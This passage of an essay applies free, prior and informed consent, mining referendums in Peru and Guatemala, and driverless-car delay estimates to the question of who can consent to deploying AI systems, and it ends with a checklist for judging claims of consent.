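Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim in international law. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, governments must consult them in order to obtain their *free, prior and informed consent* before approving projects that affect their lands. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains what each word requires:

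- Free means without intimidation, coercion or manipulation. People choose their own representatives and help to design the process, and taking part must not limit their access to services.
- Prior means that talks begin while the project is still taking shape, and that people have time to reach a decision in their own way.
- Informed means that people receive accurate information in a language they understand, including the reasons for the project, all its potential harms and whether anyone could reverse it.

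These conditions would also fit the hospital case. A patient who refused the AI ranking would still get prompt care, the board would ask for consent before it signed the contract, and patients who speak little English would learn in their own languages that the system was worse at assessing them.

The right to free, prior and informed consent belongs to a people as a whole, so individual members cannot exercise it. This protects a community from a company that buys off its members one at a time, but it leaves open what happens to members who disagree. In *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry*, Owen and Kemp (2014) find no agreed answer to how much agreement is enough, how far from the mine the affected community extends, or whether people can withdraw their consent later. They also warn that traditional ways of deciding may exclude women or young people,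 and that in a repressive country, asking people to take part may expose them to reprisals.

Governments and Indigenous advocates also disagree about what should happen after a refusal. Canada's government has described its duty as an intention to "seek consent", which suggests a project could go ahead without consent. Advocates reply that a right to consent means little if a government can ignore a refusal.

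### Refusals at Tambogrande and near Escobal

The Canadian company Manhattan Minerals wanted to dig an open-pit gold and base-metal mine in Tambogrande, a farming district in northern Peru. The mine would probably have displaced more than half of the town's 16,000 people. Residents also feared for the river that watered their mangoes and limes, a crop worth more than $100 million. The company repeatedly claimed to have local support, according to Factor Tierra's *Why Did Tambogrande Invoke the Local Referendum 22 Years Later?* (2024).

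The municipality put the question to a vote on 2 June 2002, and about 98% of valid votes were against mining. Accounts of the turnout conflict. The Northern Miner's *Locals shoot down Tambo Grande plan* reports that about 27% of 36,000 eligible voters stayed away, so roughly 26,000 voted. Down To Earth's *People's verdict ignored* (2002) gives 19,996 voters, and Factor Tierra gives nearly 40,000. Even on the lowest count, about 19,700 people voted no, or some 55% of everyone eligible.

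The dispute then shifted to whether residents had the right to decide. The Washington Times reported that the national government had withdrawn as a sponsor of the vote and did not recognise the result. Down To Earth reports that the government declared the ballot illegal. In a news report republished by Mines and Communities, the company's chief executive called the referendum a ploy by anti-globalisation activists.

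The government could point out that most people in the region were poor and that gold earned a third of Peru's export revenue, which gave Peruvians elsewhere an interest in the mine too, though they would not have lost their homes. The vote also followed a riot in which marchers burned the company's offices. This may have discouraged the mine's supporters from speaking up, but fear alone is unlikely to have produced such a large margin.

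By 2003 Manhattan was promising not to proceed without popular consent, according to a later report on Mines and Communities. That December the mining ministry told the company that it had failed to meet financial requirements, and the mine was never built. This was the outcome residents had voted for, but officials did not have to concede that the vote gave residents a right to it.

Communities near the Escobal silver mine in Guatemala were treated much more harshly when they refused consent. The mine belonged to another Canadian company, Tahoe Resources. By 2013 more than 50,000 people had voted on it in five nearby municipalities, and over 95% had opposed it. The government granted the licence anyway that April. Later that month the mine's guards fired on protesters and wounded at least six. On 1 May the president declared a state of siege in four municipalities and sent in soldiers. He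 said at first that the target was organised crime, but admitted months later that he had meant to control opposition to the mine.

The Escobal mine in Guatemala opened in 2014 and ran for three years, until a court suspended its licence because nobody had properly consulted the Xinca, an Indigenous people. The local subsidiary of Tahoe, a mining company, had denied in radio advertisements that the Xinca existed. The 2018 census later counted 264,167 of them. The Constitutional Court ruled that the mine must stay shut until the consultation was complete, and in May 2025 the Xinca's parliament announced that it refused consent.

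The lawsuit stopped the mine because the Xinca had a right to consultation that a court would enforce. The municipal votes, which included many people who were not Xinca, did not stop it. A large majority may therefore achieve less than a smaller group with a recognised right. Neighbours of a data centre, or patients ranked by software, usually have no such right, however many of them object.

### Who could consent to a general AI system

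Tambogrande's municipality could at least list its voters, but a general AI system has no host community. The same model may rank patients in one country and job applicants in another, and it also affects people who never use it.

The rule that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply here, because nobody can list those people before knowing how others will use the model. For the most capable systems, the list might include nearly everyone alive. If each of them had a veto, no company could release anything, and no government could withdraw a system that some people relied on.

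Asking each user doesn't solve the problem either. Jenkins describes an objection from Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network concerned with control over data, which argued that when an organisation combines individuals' data to describe a group, those individuals' trust does not show that the group is comfortable with the result. Suppose a thousand patients who speak little English let the hospital train its system on their records. The system will then make predictions about all patients who speak little English, including those who said no.

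Splitting the decision is more workable. Patients and nurses can decide whether their hospital uses the system. A legislature can decide what companies may build and sell, and on what conditions. People with an unusual stake, such as translators, can negotiate over what they will lose. Each decision needs its own evidence of agreement, and the usual kinds of evidence show very different things.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it fails to show |
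|---|---|---|
| Use | People prefer the product to the alternatives they have | What non-users think, or whether users could manage without it |
| Polls | How opinion divides across a population | That anyone gave permission, or what people would think after studying the question |
| Elections | Whom voters chose to govern | What voters wanted done about AI, which is one issue among many |
| Legislation | Representatives with authority approved particular rules | That most people agree, or that people abroad had a say |
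| Referendums | How voters answered one question | Whether they would accept a better proposal, or whether the right people had a vote |
| Citizens' assemblies | What a cross-section of the public concludes after hearing evidence | That people outside the assembly agree |

Legislation and referendums come closest to permission because they can bind a developer, but people on the losing side of a vote have not consented. They may have good reason to accept the result, particularly if they had a fair hearing and can try to reverse it later. The developer should still say that it has public authorisation, not that everyone agreed.

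Combining methods can make up for some of their weaknesses. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly studied the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. They had a considered proposal to vote on, and their approval gave it an authority that the assembly lacked.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They said the ban should stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

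The signatories were right to separate the two conditions. Scientists could agree that a superintelligent system was controllable while the public objected to whoever would control it, and an enthusiastic public could be wrong about the danger. The ban would also make a company wait until people had agreed, whereas a company that relies on a social licence can carry on until people object.

But the public condition is too vague to apply. "Buy-in" could mean anything from tolerating a project to voting for it, and the statement doesn't specify how to measure it or which public counts. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous support in the United States would leave out nearly everyone exposed to the risk. A company could also spend heavily on advertising to raise support and then cite a poll as evidence of buy-in.

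A stricter test of consent might require several legislatures, including those of countries without a leading AI company, to approve a specific project after citizens' assemblies had examined it. That would still leave out people whose governments don't represent them. The test would also have to be demanding at the start, because people might be unable to withdraw consent later from a system more capable than they are.

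Some people would answer that a ban needs consent too. A patient with an incurable disease might want superintelligence soon, and nobody asked her whether she was willing to wait. Her objection is serious because delay can also kill people, and in the case of driverless cars we can estimate how many.

### What a delay costs

John Stossel argues in Reason that politicians who slow the arrival of self-driving cars have "blood on their hands", because car crashes kill 100 Americans every day. He is right that keeping out a safer technology can cost lives. But a delay costs only the lives that the technology would have saved. A rough estimate is

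L = N × s × r × T

where L is the number of lives lost to the delay and N is the number of road deaths a year, which at 100 a day is 36,500. The share of all miles that driverless cars would have driven is s, the proportion by which they cut deaths per mile is r, and T is the length of the delay in years. The table shows the result for a one-year delay.

| Share of miles that driverless cars would have driven | Lives lost if they cut deaths per mile by 50% | Lives lost if they cut deaths per mile by 80% |
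|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 290 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 50% | 9,100 | 14,600 |

The 80% figure assumes that the cars reduce deaths about as much as Waymo's have reduced injury crashes, which nobody can yet confirm. The smallest share is close to the current one. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and all of Waymo's driverless miles through March 2026 add up to less than 0.01% of that.

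A one-year ban that affected only today's fleet would lead to a few more deaths, far fewer than Stossel's 100 a day suggests. The number becomes very large if the ban delays the entire rollout by a year, because every later stage then arrives a year late. If driverless cars would eventually have driven half of all miles, the total loss would equal the lives they would save in one year at that level, or 14,600 at the 80% reduction. One city's refusal probably has a much smaller effect because the company can send its cars elsewhere, although the city's residents still lose the protection.

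Empty trips would lower these estimates. If a robotaxi drove two miles for every mile a human would have driven, an 80% lower death rate per mile would reduce deaths by only 60%.

Talks with opponents also delay deployment, but they may prevent a longer delay. Suppose launching without agreement risks a backlash that leads to a five-year ban on the cars, and a year of talks makes the ban less likely. If each year of delay leads to the same number of deaths, the talks save lives overall only if they reduce the chance of a ban by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody has measured that chance, so neither developers nor opponents can assume they know whether talks would save or lose lives overall.

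An objection to deployment can often be met without refusing deployment. Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator, wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle for hire. He told Stossel that robotaxis would cost more than 100,000 jobs, and said of Waymo, "let them pay for the disruption to the labor force". A deal that allowed the cars and compensated the drivers would address much of his concern and save more lives than a ban on driverless cars. The deaths caused by delay are a strong argument against a ban when its supporters would accept an alternative.

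### When a government may proceed without majority approval

Keeping things as they are also imposes risks without consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or tired drivers, and a majority that votes to keep robotaxis out exposes them to that danger for longer. A government therefore doesn't always have to wait for majority support. American states began requiring people to wear seat belts in the 1980s although many drivers objected, and few people would now call that an abuse of power.

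The case for going ahead is strongest when:

- the technology protects people who can't protect themselves, such as pedestrians
- outsiders have checked the safety evidence for the conditions in which people will use it
- elected representatives make the decision openly and can reverse it
- the people who lose most receive compensation or help.

A state legislature could meet all four by allowing robotaxis on city streets similar to those where they have a good safety record, creating a fund for drivers, and setting a date to review the decision. It could not yet use that record to justify allowing them on icy roads, because the evidence comes from warmer places.

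A government should not proceed without the consent of people who have a right to refuse. Patients have this right over medical treatment, and the advocates argue that Indigenous peoples have it over projects on their land. A government also shouldn't put one group at greater risk for everyone else's benefit when a fairer arrangement is available. This would rule out the hospital's original plan, because nurses could keep assessing the patients for whom the system works badly. A government that has to silence opponents, as Guatemala's did, can no longer claim to act on the public's behalf.

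Superintelligence fails the test for a different reason. The possible benefits are enormous, and so is the loss from delaying them. But if the system escaped human control, no later vote could reverse the decision, and the people harmed would include many who had no part in it. A government that wants to go ahead would need much stronger evidence and much wider agreement than it needs for a driverless taxi.

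These arguments apply to governments that answer to voters. A developer can put them to a legislature, but it can't act on them alone.

### A checklist for claims of consent

Someone judging a developer's claim can ask the following questions. A bad answer to the first is enough to defeat the claim.

| Question | Consent looks real | Consent is absent | Consent looks manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
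| Could people refuse? | Yes, without losing anything they were entitled to | No, the project would have gone ahead anyway | Only by giving up a service they needed |
| When did the developer ask? | While it could still change or drop the plan | Never | After signing the contract |
| What did people know? | The main risks and who would bear them | Little or nothing | Only the favourable figures |
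| Who answered? | The people affected, or representatives they chose | Nobody | People the developer picked |
| Who reports the answer? | An independent body, which also counts the refusals | Nobody, and the developer relies on silence | The developer, which withholds the questions it asked |
| Can people change their minds? | Yes, by a known procedure | No | The developer promises to listen but sets no procedure |
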